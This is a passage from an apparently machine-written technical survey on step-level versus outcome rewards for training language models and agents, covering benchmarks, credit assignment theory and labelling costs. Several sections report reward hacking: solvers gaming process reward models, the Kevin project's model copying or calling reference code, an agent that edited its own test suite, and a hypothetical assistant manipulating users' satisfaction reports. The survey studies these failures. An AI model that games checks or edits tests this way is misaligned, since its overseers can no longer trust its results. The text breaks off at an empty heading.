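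However, a model that finds errors better doesn't always choose answers better. Gadetsky and colleagues had various reward models pick one of eight solutions to each problem. The two smaller models just named, which were 30 points apart on ProcessBench, picked a correct answer 60.0% and 60.4% of the time. A perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%. Most of the reward models scored within a point of one another, including one that Gadetsky and colleagues had trained without any labels. Its training signal came from the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" markers placed after each step. For choosing final answers, the source of the step labels made hardly any difference in this test.

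Another family of methods, known as implicit process rewards, trains a reward model on outcome labels alone. The model is built so that its score for an unfinished solution can be read as an estimate of the eventual reward, and step rewards are derived from those estimates. When Fan, Cong and colleagues reimplemented one such method with 197,000 labelled solutions, it scored 41.5 on ProcessBench.

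Fan, Cong and colleagues' own method, TIPS, did much better with 3,200 labelled solutions. A language model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole. Training rewards it only for the verdict. This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2, above GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and below the older o1-mini (87.9). Uesato and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when an outcome model learned to check steps because that was the easiest way to predict the answer. But with a weaker starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the step labels peaked early and then got worse while verdicts on the whole solution kept improving. Fan's team suspects that the model had found a shortcut to the verdict.

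*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) takes its step labels from formal proof, without human raters. Language models wrote mathematical proofs in which each sentence came with a matching step in Lean, a programming language whose software checks proofs mechanically. Steps before the first failure in Lean count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect. The dataset contains 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps.

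In a comparison with equal training, a verifier trained on Lean labels beat one trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks, by between 4.1 and 14.4 points. The PRM800K verifier led by 8.1 points on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble its training data. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of their gain comes from the labels and how much from training on proofs. The practical gain was small when the verifiers had to choose among 16 proofs of Olympiad-level problems. The verifier trained on Lean labels picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for random choice.

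Even a mechanical checker gives noisy labels, because Lean checks the formal step but the label goes on the accompanying sentence. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed a sample, it found a mistake in only 27 of 47 proofs labeled "incorrect". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then discarded the failure categories that came mostly from the formal encoding. In each of the two largest remaining categories, Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound.

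### Training against a process reward model

Choosing among finished solutions puts limited pressure on a reward model, while reinforcement learning applies pressure over hundreds of updates. Gadetsky and colleagues tested two process reward models in both uses, one trained on the human labels in PRM800K and the other the version without labels. When choosing among eight solutions, the two were practically equal, at 60.0% and 60.1%.

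The two reward models behaved very differently in reinforcement learning. Each solution's reward depended approximately on its worst step, so several high-scoring steps couldn't make up for a bad one. With the reward model trained on human labels, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed into gaming the reward within 50 updates, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one did so after several hundred. With the reward model trained without human labels, both mathematics models finished training without signs of gaming. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model eventually gamed both reward models.

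Human step labels helped before the collapse. The last usable version of the 1.5-billion-parameter solver answered 74.7% of problems correctly on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 70.0% for a solver rewarded only for checked answers. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain why their unlabelled model was harder to game. The results show that a process reward model can score finished solutions accurately and still fail quickly as a training signal, a use that Lightman and colleagues did not test. Uesato and colleagues had trained against a process reward model without reporting a collapse, but their procedure was gentler, with at most five rounds in which the solver imitated its own best-scoring steps.

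DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score individual steps, early in its work on the R1 reasoning model but dropped them, according to the account of the R1 report in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Its reasons were that fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning, that the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and that a process reward model inevitably gets gamed and has to be retrained. DeepSeek instead used simple rules that check the answer and its format.

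*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports gaming of a reward model for helpfulness, which hurt performance on tasks that need complex reasoning. Any learned reward model can be gamed under enough optimization pressure, so only the objections about defining and judging steps are specific to process supervision.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, also attribute the limited use of learned process reward models in reinforcement learning to the cost of labels and to gaming. They argue that outcome rewards already supply some credit for single steps. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training favours attempts that score above the group's average. If four attempts begin with the same words and three of them succeed, training treats the shared opening as if it had earned a reward of 0.75. They found that such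 overlaps are common in mathematics training. Agent runs of two hundred steps are likely to diverge early, and after that each step's credit depends only on the outcome of its own run.

### From mathematics to agents

Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that their GSM8K results might not carry over to other domains. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages wrong steps. In other domains, bad conduct can raise the score, and they give the example of an assistant that manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction. If they are right, the GSM8K experiment understates the harm that outcome supervision does in those domains, which would be a reason to give agents step-level feedback.

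The *Kevin* project (2025) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. Each task came with a slow reference version to improve on. In early experiments, small models often collected the reward by copying the reference version or calling it from inside their own programs. The developers explain that when a model can't solve a task, cheating may be the only thing that earns a reward, so training heavily reinforces it. They switched to a stronger model, which cheated more subtly. On tasks that required merging several operations, it merged the trivial ones and left the computationally heavy one untouched. The developers then gave zero reward to any program that used the reference library's functions.

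A rater reading the steps would probably have caught the copying, since the call to the reference version is visible in the code. The case for step-level feedback on agents is strongest in situations like this, where a single step is plainly illegitimate but the score rewards it anyway. The labels in *AgentProcessBench* confirm that successful agent runs can contain wrong steps.

The evidence from mathematics also relies on the converse assumption, that a solution is right if all its steps are right. For a proof, this is what correctness means. Lightman and colleagues use this assumption when they note that, without an answer to check, judging a solution is the same task as finding its first mistake. The assumption also explains why the product of the step probabilities works as a score for the whole solution, and why their four scoring rules gave results within a point of one another. On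 the tool-using tasks of Nath and colleagues, by contrast, the choice of rule for combining step scores made a large difference.

TIPS helped less on agent runs. One Qwen model gained 24.9 points on ProcessBench but 5.4 points on *AgentProcessBench*, where the share of first errors it found rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. The two scores measure different things, but the gap is large. Another Qwen model gained 17.2 points on one agent test set and lost 3.2 on another. Fan, Cong and colleagues explain the smaller benefit by noting that an agent can fail without taking any step that is wrong in itself, for example by missing an action, gathering too little evidence or exploring unproductively.

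Their analysis expresses the link between steps and outcomes as a formula. Let $D$ be the true verdict on the run, $Y$ the true labels of its steps, $Z$ the reasoning that the verifier writes, and $R$ what the verifier represents internally before it starts to reason. Then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how much information the reasoning must contain about the steps. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is how uncertain the verdict is before any reasoning, $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty corresponding to the verifier's error rate $P_e$, and $H(D \mid Y,R)$ is how uncertain the verdict remains for someone who knows every step label.

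If the verdict starts as an even bet, its uncertainty is 1 bit, and a verifier that gets 10% of verdicts wrong leaves about 0.47 bits. In mathematics, the step labels nearly determine the verdict, so the last term is close to zero and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If the step labels of an agent run leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the right side is negative and the formula guarantees nothing. The billing program is an extreme case, because all six steps could get good labels while the run as a whole is a failure. The labels would then not help distinguish it from an honest repair.

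The checker is also harder to protect in agent tasks. A solver can't alter the answer key of a mathematics problem or the Lean software, and it can't make an invalid proof pass by editing the theorem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hope to extend their method to other areas that have exact checkers, and suggest test suites for code. A test suite is a good checker only if the agent can't change it, and the agent's only change to the billing program was to its test suite.

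The 78.2% came from selecting among many attempts, which is harder to do with agents. Writing 1,860 solutions to a mathematics problem uses only computing time. Repeating an hour-long agent task takes far longer, and an agent that issues refunds or sends emails can't make several attempts and keep the best one. It can still practise in a simulation, or propose several next actions and carry out one, but then the reward model has to judge an action before its consequences are known.

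Finally, people have to be able to judge the steps, which Uesato and colleagues point out takes more understanding than judging outcomes. For example, a computer can improve a chip's layout by measuring its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision would take an expert. The mathematics solutions were short, with about six labelled steps each on GSM8K and about eleven in PRM800K. Raters on GSM8K agreed about the first mistake far more often than the students in *LongRCA Bench* agreed about the step that caused an agent's failure. DeepSeek had trouble defining where one step ends and the next begins, which is less of a problem for agents because each tool call marks a boundary. It also had trouble judging whether an intermediate step is correct. That is harder with agents, since a tool call has no rules of algebra to satisfy and its value often depends on what the agent does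 next.

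## Finding the step that earned the result

Raters who can't judge a tool call by itself may still find it easy to choose the better of two finished runs. But their choice applies to whole runs, so the training procedure has to work out which steps made a run better or worse.

The simplest procedure reinforces every step of an approved run and discourages every step of a rejected one. In the kettle example, it would punish the order lookup along with the refund. Over many runs, this mistake mostly averages out because the agent looks up orders in approved runs too. The rewards and punishments for lookups roughly cancel, while premature refunds appear almost only in rejected runs.

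The correction can take a long time. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, developers would need about 200 runs with the step and 200 without it before the difference reached two standard errors. Even that assumes the two sets of runs are otherwise alike, which they often aren't. If the agent tends to write careful replies in the same runs in which it checks the courier's page, the page visit gets some of the credit that belongs to the reply.

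### Splitting a choice among the steps

A reward model can learn to divide the credit. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, paid contractors to watch pairs of video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors chose the one they preferred. The reward model gave every moment of a clip its own score, and the probability of choosing clip A over clip B depended on the difference between the two totals:

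$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_t r(a_t) - \sum_t r(b_t)\right)}}$$

Here $r(a_t)$ is the score of step $t$ in A, and $r(b_t)$ is the score of step $t$ in B. The formula is the usual one for comparing two outputs, except that it sums scores over steps instead of using a single score for each output. The contractors didn't score individual movements, but the fitted model scores every movement, and reinforcement learning can use those scores as rewards.

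On eight simple simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which would help the agent learn sooner what works.

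The formula is still standard. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing which clips to show raters, assumes that the summed reward determines the rater's choice, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) calls the approach the standard framework.

An invented set of comparisons shows how step scores come out of it. Suppose that the shop's support agent takes only three kinds of step for a kettle that has already shipped. It can look up the order, send a return label, or refund the customer at once. Many raters compare the following runs:

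| Run A | Run B | Share choosing A | Difference between the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, return label | Lookup, refund | 88% | 2 |
| Lookup, return label | Return label | 73% | 1 |

Inverting the formula gives the last column, where a share $p$ implies a score difference of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Both runs in the first row contain a lookup, so its score cancels, and the return label must score 2 more than the refund. In the second row the return label cancels, so the lookup must score 1. These scores also predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made. A run with a lookup and a refund should score 1 − 2 = −1 relative to a run with only a return label, so about 27% of raters should prefer the run with the lookup.

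A real reward model learns its scores gradually. In the simplest version, which stores one score for each kind of step, each comparison raises the score of every step in the preferred run and lowers the score of every step in the other. The change is proportional to $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave the rater's choice before the update. This factor is 0.5 if the model gave the two runs even odds, and 0.12 if it gave the rater's choice 88%. If a lookup occurs in both runs, the two changes cancel and its score stays the same.

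A person's choice between two unrelated runs of 20 steps changes the scores of up to 40 steps, most of which had little to do with the choice. Comparisons can separate the scores of different kinds of step only when those kinds appear in different combinations across runs. If the agent starts every run with a lookup, no number of comparisons will show what the lookup is worth.

Differences in run length cause another difficulty. Christiano and colleagues compared clips of equal length, so adding the same amount to every step's score would not have changed any prediction. The comparisons therefore couldn't determine the overall level of the scores, and the researchers set the average to zero. Agent runs vary greatly in length, so adding a small positive amount to every step would favour long runs, and a negative amount would favour short ones, whatever the agent did.

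Christiano and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty of credit assignment by showing raters short clips instead of complete runs, but very short clips worked less well. In the robotics tasks, training on single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result, and in some games people found single frames harder to compare because they lacked context. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, and the time raters take also depends on clip length.

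### How many bits a label carries

Information theory gives a rough measure of how little information a run-level verdict can contribute. A label with prior probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. If 95% of an agent's runs fail, the label "failed" carries about 0.07 bits because it is predictable. The label "succeeded" carries about 4.3 bits but applies to only one run in twenty, so the average verdict carries about 0.29 bits.

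Suppose a failed run has 20 steps and the first error is equally likely to be at any of them. A rater who locates it supplies $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, 58 times as much information as the label "failed". If raters gave a verdict on every run and also located the first error in the failed ones, they would supply an average of about 4.4 bits per run.

These figures are an upper limit on the information gained by locating the error. Errors that cluster near the start, as in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, are easier to guess in advance, so locating them provides fewer bits. Raters' mistakes also reduce the information. If a rater names the right step 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 19 at random, the label provides about 0.8 bits, which is still more than ten times as much as the label "failed".

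The gap narrows as the agent improves. When half the runs succeed, a verdict gives a full bit of information, the most that a choice between two runs can give. Developers can get more from run-level feedback by giving the agent tasks that it fails about half the time. Counting bits also measures only the uncertainty about which step went wrong. If a run has no single wrong step, as in the billing program, a rater asked to locate one gives a misleading answer.

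### One label per segment

Labels on segments of several consecutive steps fall between step labels and run labels. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically how much dividing runs into more segments helps. In their model, a run has $H$ steps divided into $m$ segments of equal length, and each step has a hidden reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. The agent gets one label per segment and has to infer the rewards from the labels.

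Du and colleagues measure success by regret. For each run, they subtract the expected reward of the agent's behaviour from the reward that the best possible behaviour would have earned. Regret is the sum of these differences over all $K$ runs, so an agent that learns quickly has low regret.

They first consider thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, where the chance of a thumbs-up is a logistic function of the segment's summed reward. The regret of their algorithm then has an upper bound with the factor

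$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor on every task, except for an arbitrarily small reduction in the exponent. The next table gives the factor's size when $H r_{\max} = 10$. The last two columns compare an agent that earns the maximum reward at every step with one that earns 90% of it.

| Segments per run | Factor in the regret | Thumbs-up per segment, maximum reward | Thumbs-up per segment, 90% of it |
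|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 99.995% | 99.988% |
| 2 | 12.2 | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 88.1% | 85.8% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 73.1% | 71.1% |

With one label per run, the total reward falls where the logistic function flattens out, so nearly every run gets a thumbs-up. The better agent gets a thumbs-down about once in 22,000 runs and the worse agent about once in 8,100, so telling them apart takes a huge number of runs. With five segments, each segment's total reward is smaller and falls on the steep part of the curve, where a small difference in reward noticeably changes how often each label appears.

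Five segments also require five labels per run, and regret is measured over runs, not labels, but the advantage is still large. The lower bound on regret also contains a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, so if regret followed that bound exactly, it would be about 24 times lower with five segments than with one. Average regret per run falls with the square root of the number of runs, so one-label feedback would need about 600 times as many runs, or 120 times as many labels, to reach the same average regret.

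Du and colleagues simulated 100-step tasks with $H r_{\max} = 50$ and found that regret fell rapidly when they used more segments, as the theory predicts. A formula produced all the labels, so the experiments test the mathematics but not whether human raters have a fixed standard and give almost every good run a thumbs-up, as the model assumes. Raters who compare two runs can avoid the flat part of the curve if the runs are close in quality, because their choice then depends on a small difference between totals.

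When each label is instead a number, equal to the segment's summed reward plus random noise, the best achievable regret no longer depends on $m$, apart from logarithmic terms. Five segment scores give more observations than one run score, but each covers only a fifth of the run. Adding them up gives the same total with the same amount of noise, and regret depends only on the total. In simulations with numeric labels, regret hardly changed with the number of segments.

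If people could score whole runs accurately, they would have little reason to score smaller parts, at least under this model. But people find consistent scoring harder than comparing, which is why Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons. Even when a program supplied the exact total reward of each clip, training on the totals worked much worse than training on comparisons in the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

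A rater would naturally divide an agent's work where one subtask ends and the next begins, which rarely gives equal segments. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to unequal segments with thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. It also describes situations by a set of features, which suits large problems better than the earlier model's short list of possible situations. The algorithm accepts any division, and the division can change from run to run, but the bound on its regret is lowest when the segments are equal.

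Most of the penalty comes from the longest segment. Part of the bound is the square root of a sum in which a segment of $\ell$ steps contributes roughly $e^{\ell r_{\max}}$. With $H r_{\max} = 10$, two equal segments contribute about 150 each. If one segment instead has 80% of the steps, it contributes nearly 3,000 and the other about 7, so this part of the bound is about three times as large.

Liu and colleagues give an upper bound for one algorithm, in a setting where the agent already knows how its actions change the environment. They give no matching lower bound for unequal segments, so they haven't proved that equal segments are best, and a better algorithm might still gain from a well-chosen division. Their model also doesn't account for the possibility that people judge a complete subtask more reliably than an arbitrary stretch of steps. Du and colleagues mention this possibility when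 they motivate segment labels, using the example of a car journey that a rater can judge by its intersections and parking manoeuvres.

### Agents trained on automatic labels

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), which trains a language-model agent on comparisons of runs, segments and steps. HPL uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred behaviour more probable and rejected behaviour less probable without a separate reward model.

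HPL starts from expert runs, which GPT-4o generated, and builds three kinds of comparison:

- For runs, it compares an expert run with a worse attempt by the agent.
- For steps, it stops an expert run at some point, lets the agent choose the next action and finish the task, and compares the result with the rest of the expert run.
- For segments, it divides the expert run into subtasks and compares each one with a stretch of the same length by the agent.

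The step comparisons cover everything that happened after the step, so they still mix the effect of one choice with the effects of later ones.

HPL estimates a segment's value by letting the agent continue from the end of the segment five times and averaging the final scores. These estimates are noisy. If the agent succeeds half the time from some point, five attempts will give an estimate of 20% or lower, or 80% or higher, more than a third of the time. Gao and colleagues argue that a small number of continuations is better used on segments than on single steps, because each estimate then covers several actions. Training starts with short segments whose estimated values are far apart and adds harder ones later.

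They tested HPL on household tasks in a simulated home (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and database queries (InterCode-SQL). The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average covers six scores, including two more from the shopping and database tasks.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar settings | ALFWorld, new settings | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | Average of six scores |
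|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of expert runs | 67.6 | 73.6 | 31.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| Run comparisons (ETO) | 72.6 | 77.9 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Step comparisons (IPR) | 73.1 | 78.1 | 33.7 | 67.2 | 63.8 |
| HPL | 82.6 | 84.1 | 35.2 | 68.5 | 67.3 |

The difference between run comparisons and step comparisons was within the variation between repeated training runs. HPL did better than both, but most of its lead came from ALFWorld, where it beat step comparisons by 6 to 10 points. On the other two benchmarks, it beat them by about 1.5 points or less. Removing the segment comparisons hurt HPL more than removing either of the other two kinds. Some of the gain came from the order of training. In a separate test, the average fell from 67.8 to 65.3 when the agent saw all the segments from the start.

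Where HPL divided the runs mattered less for this model. The model averaged 67.3 when GPT-4o chose the boundaries by subtask and 66.3 with fixed three-step segments. The difference was larger for a smaller model, 59.4 against 56.7. This is slight evidence that meaningful segments help, but the comparison involved no human raters, who might benefit from them more than a training procedure does.

Gao and colleagues also prove that segment comparisons can be much less noisy than run or step comparisons and hardly more biased. In their formula, the required segment length depends on $\gamma$, the weight on later rewards, and grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a permitted bias of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the required length is 757 steps. They describe their benchmarks as having $\gamma$ close to 1, so the proof does little to explain why short segments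 worked.

A separate team extracted step rewards from ranked runs alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, call their method iStar. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and an automatic check or a scoring model sorts them into better and worse runs. A second language model then trains on pairs of these runs, so that the actions in the better runs become more probable under it. The reward for a step compares the two models:

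$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action with its reasoning, $h_t$ is the history before it, $\pi_\phi$ is the action's probability under the second model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is its probability under the agent before the agent's latest update, and $\beta$ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.05. An action that is twice as probable under the second model earns about 0.035, and one that is half as probable earns about −0.035.

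The probability of all the actions in a run is the product of the probabilities of the separate actions, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The step rewards therefore add up to the second model's overall preference for the run, and training on pairs of runs fits exactly the preference model formula that Christiano and colleagues used.

iStar then adds two quantities for each step, one for how the run's outcome compares with the other attempts and one for how the step's reward compares with those of the other steps. A poor step in a successful run gets less reinforcement than a good one. The reverse also holds, because a step with a high enough reward can be reinforced even in a run that failed.

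On WebShop, adding iStar to RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that otherwise uses only outcomes, raised the success rate from 77.4% to 86.5%. On a visual version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where a wrong push can be impossible to undo, the rate rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares attempts that reach identical situations, scored 84.1% on WebShop. Its results varied by almost four points between training runs, so iStar's lead over it there is uncertain.

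The gains were smaller in SOTOPIA, where two language models play out a social situation and a model scores how well each achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. On the hard situations, iStar raised a Llama model's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report these as gains of 14% and 48%, but the scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

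They also tested rewarding each token (a word or piece of a word), which gave 82.0% on WebShop, compared with 89.1% for step rewards in the same test. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before comparing attempts gave 81.3%, and outcome rewards alone gave 76.6%. Each figure comes from one training run, so only the largest differences mean much. The results suggest that rewarding smaller units helps up to a point, but that rewards for single tokens are too noisy for long runs.

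Neither HPL nor iStar used human judgements. The test environments scored runs automatically to determine which were better, except in SOTOPIA, where a model scored them. iStar requires only a comparison of two runs, so developers could in principle use human choices instead. These would be noisier and far scarcer than automatic ones, and the published experiments don't show how well iStar would work with them.

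### Agents trained on human step labels

People did supply step labels for *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). Eight software engineers spent four weeks using SimPref, an interface for steering characters in simulated social events. Each time a character had to plan, act, speak or rate the importance of a memory, GPT-4o proposed three outputs, and an engineer chose one or wrote a better one. The engineers saw only what the character knew at the time, so they judged each output without knowing what would happen next. Their choices produced 57,239 pairs, each with an accepted and a rejected output.

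The researchers trained three open models to imitate the accepted outputs, then used DPO to train them to prefer those outputs to the rejected ones. They tested the models on ten new events, and two model judges scored complete runs on five-point scales. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for doing things at the right time rose from 1.71 to 2.76 after imitation and was 2.70 after DPO, while characters that people steered scored 3.07. A larger Qwen model's characters spent 8% of their time organising the event before training and 36% afterwards.

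These results show that training on single steps can improve behaviour over three simulated days. They are weaker evidence for the value of the human choices. GPT-4o wrote all but 1,217 of the accepted outputs, so the small models may have improved largely by imitating a stronger one. The DPO stage is a better test because it contrasts outputs people chose with ones they rejected. Averaged over the three models, it added 0.21 points for being in the right place and 0.08 for the quality of interactions, and it made almost no difference on the other three scales.

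The engineers' choices differed from GPT-4o's ranking of its own proposals. For actions, they picked its top-ranked proposal 39.6% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But only one engineer labelled each step, so it's unknown how often two engineers would have agreed. The study also included no agents trained on human labels for whole runs, so it can't show whether step labels or whole-run labels are better.

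### When step values don't add up

The preference model, the segment theory and iStar all assume that the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps. This assumption can fail in the kettle example. The comparisons made the lookup worth 1, and the formula gives it that value in every run. But raters may think it worse to look up the order, see that the kettle has shipped and refund it anyway than to refund it without looking. If 73% of them prefer the refund without the lookup, the lookup is worth 1 before a return label and −1 before a refund.

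A reward model that gives every lookup the same score can't represent both. If the two kinds of comparison are equally common, the best single score is 0, and the model predicts an even split in both cases. More comparisons won't fix this, because the error comes from the model's formula.

The model can avoid the problem if a step's score depends on everything before it. Christiano and colleagues mention this option, and iStar uses it. A refund that follows a lookup can then score lower than a refund without one, and the totals match the raters' choices again.

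But once scores can depend on the whole history, any judgement of a run can be written as a sum of step scores. The last step could get the run's entire value and every other step 0, or each step could get the change it made in the run's expected value. The two totals differ only by a constant that is the same for all attempts at a task, so both versions predict the same choices, and no set of comparisons between finished runs can show which is right.

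Gao, Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to walk to a fridge, open it and take an apple. They point out that rewarding any single action in isolation can't capture what the three are worth together. Comparisons of finished attempts would be equally consistent with scores of 0, 0 and 1 for the three actions and with a third for each. To narrow this down, someone has to judge unfinished attempts, for example by comparing an agent standing at an open fridge with one still in the hallway. Step and segment labels provide this kind of judgement.

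The division matters most when $\gamma$ is low. An agent that learns from the sum of all later rewards aims for the same total under either version, although it may learn faster under one. With $\gamma$ at 0, scores of 0, 0 and 1 would give an agent no reason to walk to the fridge.

Adding up step scores can also let many small gains outweigh an unacceptable step. Suppose that an agent takes 50 sensible steps worth 0.1 each and also deletes the shop's customer records. If no step can score below −1, the run totals at least 4, while a run of 20 sensible steps with no deletion totals only 2. Multiplying step probabilities avoids this, because one step with a probability near zero brings the whole product near zero, but this method did badly on the tool-using tasks of Nath and colleagues.

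The segment theory depends on the same assumption. Its result that numeric scores make finer segments unnecessary holds only if the segment scores add up to the score of the run. If step 40 is harmful only because of what the agent did at step 3, a rater who scores the two steps in separate segments may give both good marks. Dividing the run then loses information that a single score for the whole run would have kept. The six changes to the billing program are an example of this.

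## What the labels cost

Raters spend most of their time reading, whether they label one step or a whole run. The cost of human feedback therefore depends mainly on how much of a run each rater has to read and how many raters read it. Papers usually report the number of labels, which is only a rough guide to either.

### Step labels in mathematics

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. They trained on about 800,000 of those labels, covering 75,000 solutions. The rest came from quality control or from tasks that raters could not complete.

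To join the main phase of the project, raters had to label 30 quality-control problems in which Lightman and colleagues had already marked the wrong steps, and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed another 10 to 20 such problems at random into each later round of collection so that they could remove raters whose work had got worse.

In the early phase of the project, before the switch to complete solutions, many of the alternatives raters labelled for each step were repetitive, and raters spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. That phase produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

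Uesato and colleagues asked raters to mark the first major mistake in each solution and used its position to label every step. All 9,856 step labels came from marks on 1,560 solutions. The researchers originally also asked raters to write a corrected version of the mistaken step, but stopped because they could not explain the task precisely enough or measure agreement on it.

Uesato and colleagues had trouble finding suitable raters even for grade-school problems. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed a test that required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. Four of the 21 proved unreliable, and removing them meant discarding about a fifth of the training data.

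Measuring reasoning error took more reading than labeling the training set. The training set began as about 2,000 solutions. One person read each solution and a second person read a fifth of them, for roughly 2,400 readings. To compare ten systems, two raters each read 200 solutions per system, for 4,000 readings. Developers who want to know whether their agent reaches good results by bad steps need this kind of reading even if they train only on outcomes.

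Outcome labels for these problems cost almost nothing, because a program checks each answer against the known one. Uesato and colleagues estimate that a final answer gives the model one to four tokens of supervision per problem, whereas a written solution gives it hundreds. The two approaches still led to similar numbers of wrong answers, so outcome labels were better value for anyone who cared only about the answer.

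### Choosing which solutions to label

Developers can also save money by choosing carefully what raters see, a technique called active learning. Lightman and colleagues did this by sending raters solutions that had wrong answers but that their current reward model scored highly. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labeling them is likely to teach it something.

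Lightman and colleagues measured the benefit in a simulation, again using labels from the large process reward model in place of human ones. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. They selected 80% of the solutions from the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% from the highest-scoring ones among the rest. Based on how fast performance improved with more data, they estimate that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

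The figure counts solutions, and a convincing wrong solution probably takes a person longer to judge than an obviously wrong one, so the saving in hours may be smaller. In the real project, the researchers also retrained the reward model between rounds of collection. When they tried this in the simulation, the process was unstable and the resulting models were no better.

This kind of selection also depends on an automatic answer check to identify which convincing solutions are wrong. If developers cannot automatically check an agent's results, they could still pick the runs that a reward model scores highest, but they would not know which had failed until somebody read them.

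### Hours spent on agent runs

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on runs by agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers. The final set has 1,019 runs, some 100 steps long, and labelling took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run.

Those hours include the time three graduate students spent independently judging each of 1,128 runs. Two senior reviewers then discussed the 282 runs on which the students had disagreed, and the team discarded 109 runs and rechecked the hardest cases. Because the hours also cover these reviews, the 3,384 individual readings averaged less than 14 minutes each. In that time, a student was supposed to look at every screenshot, thought and action, give a verdict with written reasons, and either rate the quality of a successful run or classify the errors behind a failed one.

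*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the time spent labelling several other collections of agent runs. For TRAIL, one person spent an average of 35 minutes locating and classifying the errors in each run, and four others then spent 20 minutes each checking the work, for a total of 115 minutes per run. For Who&When, three experts spent a combined 84.3 hours identifying the agent and the step responsible for each failure in 184 runs. Ma and colleagues report this as 27.5 minutes per annotator per run, but 84.3 hours divided by 184 runs is 27.5 minutes for all three together, or about nine minutes each.

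In *Counsel* (2026), annotators reviewed errors that a model had flagged and judged whether the model was right. This took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 minutes for a run with data-analysis code.

| Collection | What people decided | People per run | Total minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSReward | Whether the run succeeded, with reasons and ratings | 3, and 2 more after a disagreement | 47 |
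| Who&When | Which agent and step caused the failure | 3 | 27.5 |
| TRAIL | Where the errors were and of what kind | 5 | 115 |
| Counsel, customer service | Whether flagged errors were real | Usually 1 | 20 |
| Counsel, data analysis | Whether flagged errors were real | Usually 1 | 30 |

Judging whole runs took more time in OSReward than locating a single step did in Who&When. The runs, the tasks and the amount of checking all differed, so this doesn't show that whole-run verdicts are generally more expensive. But it does suggest that the number of people who read each run can affect the budget more than whether they label the whole run or a single step.

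### The first-error rule

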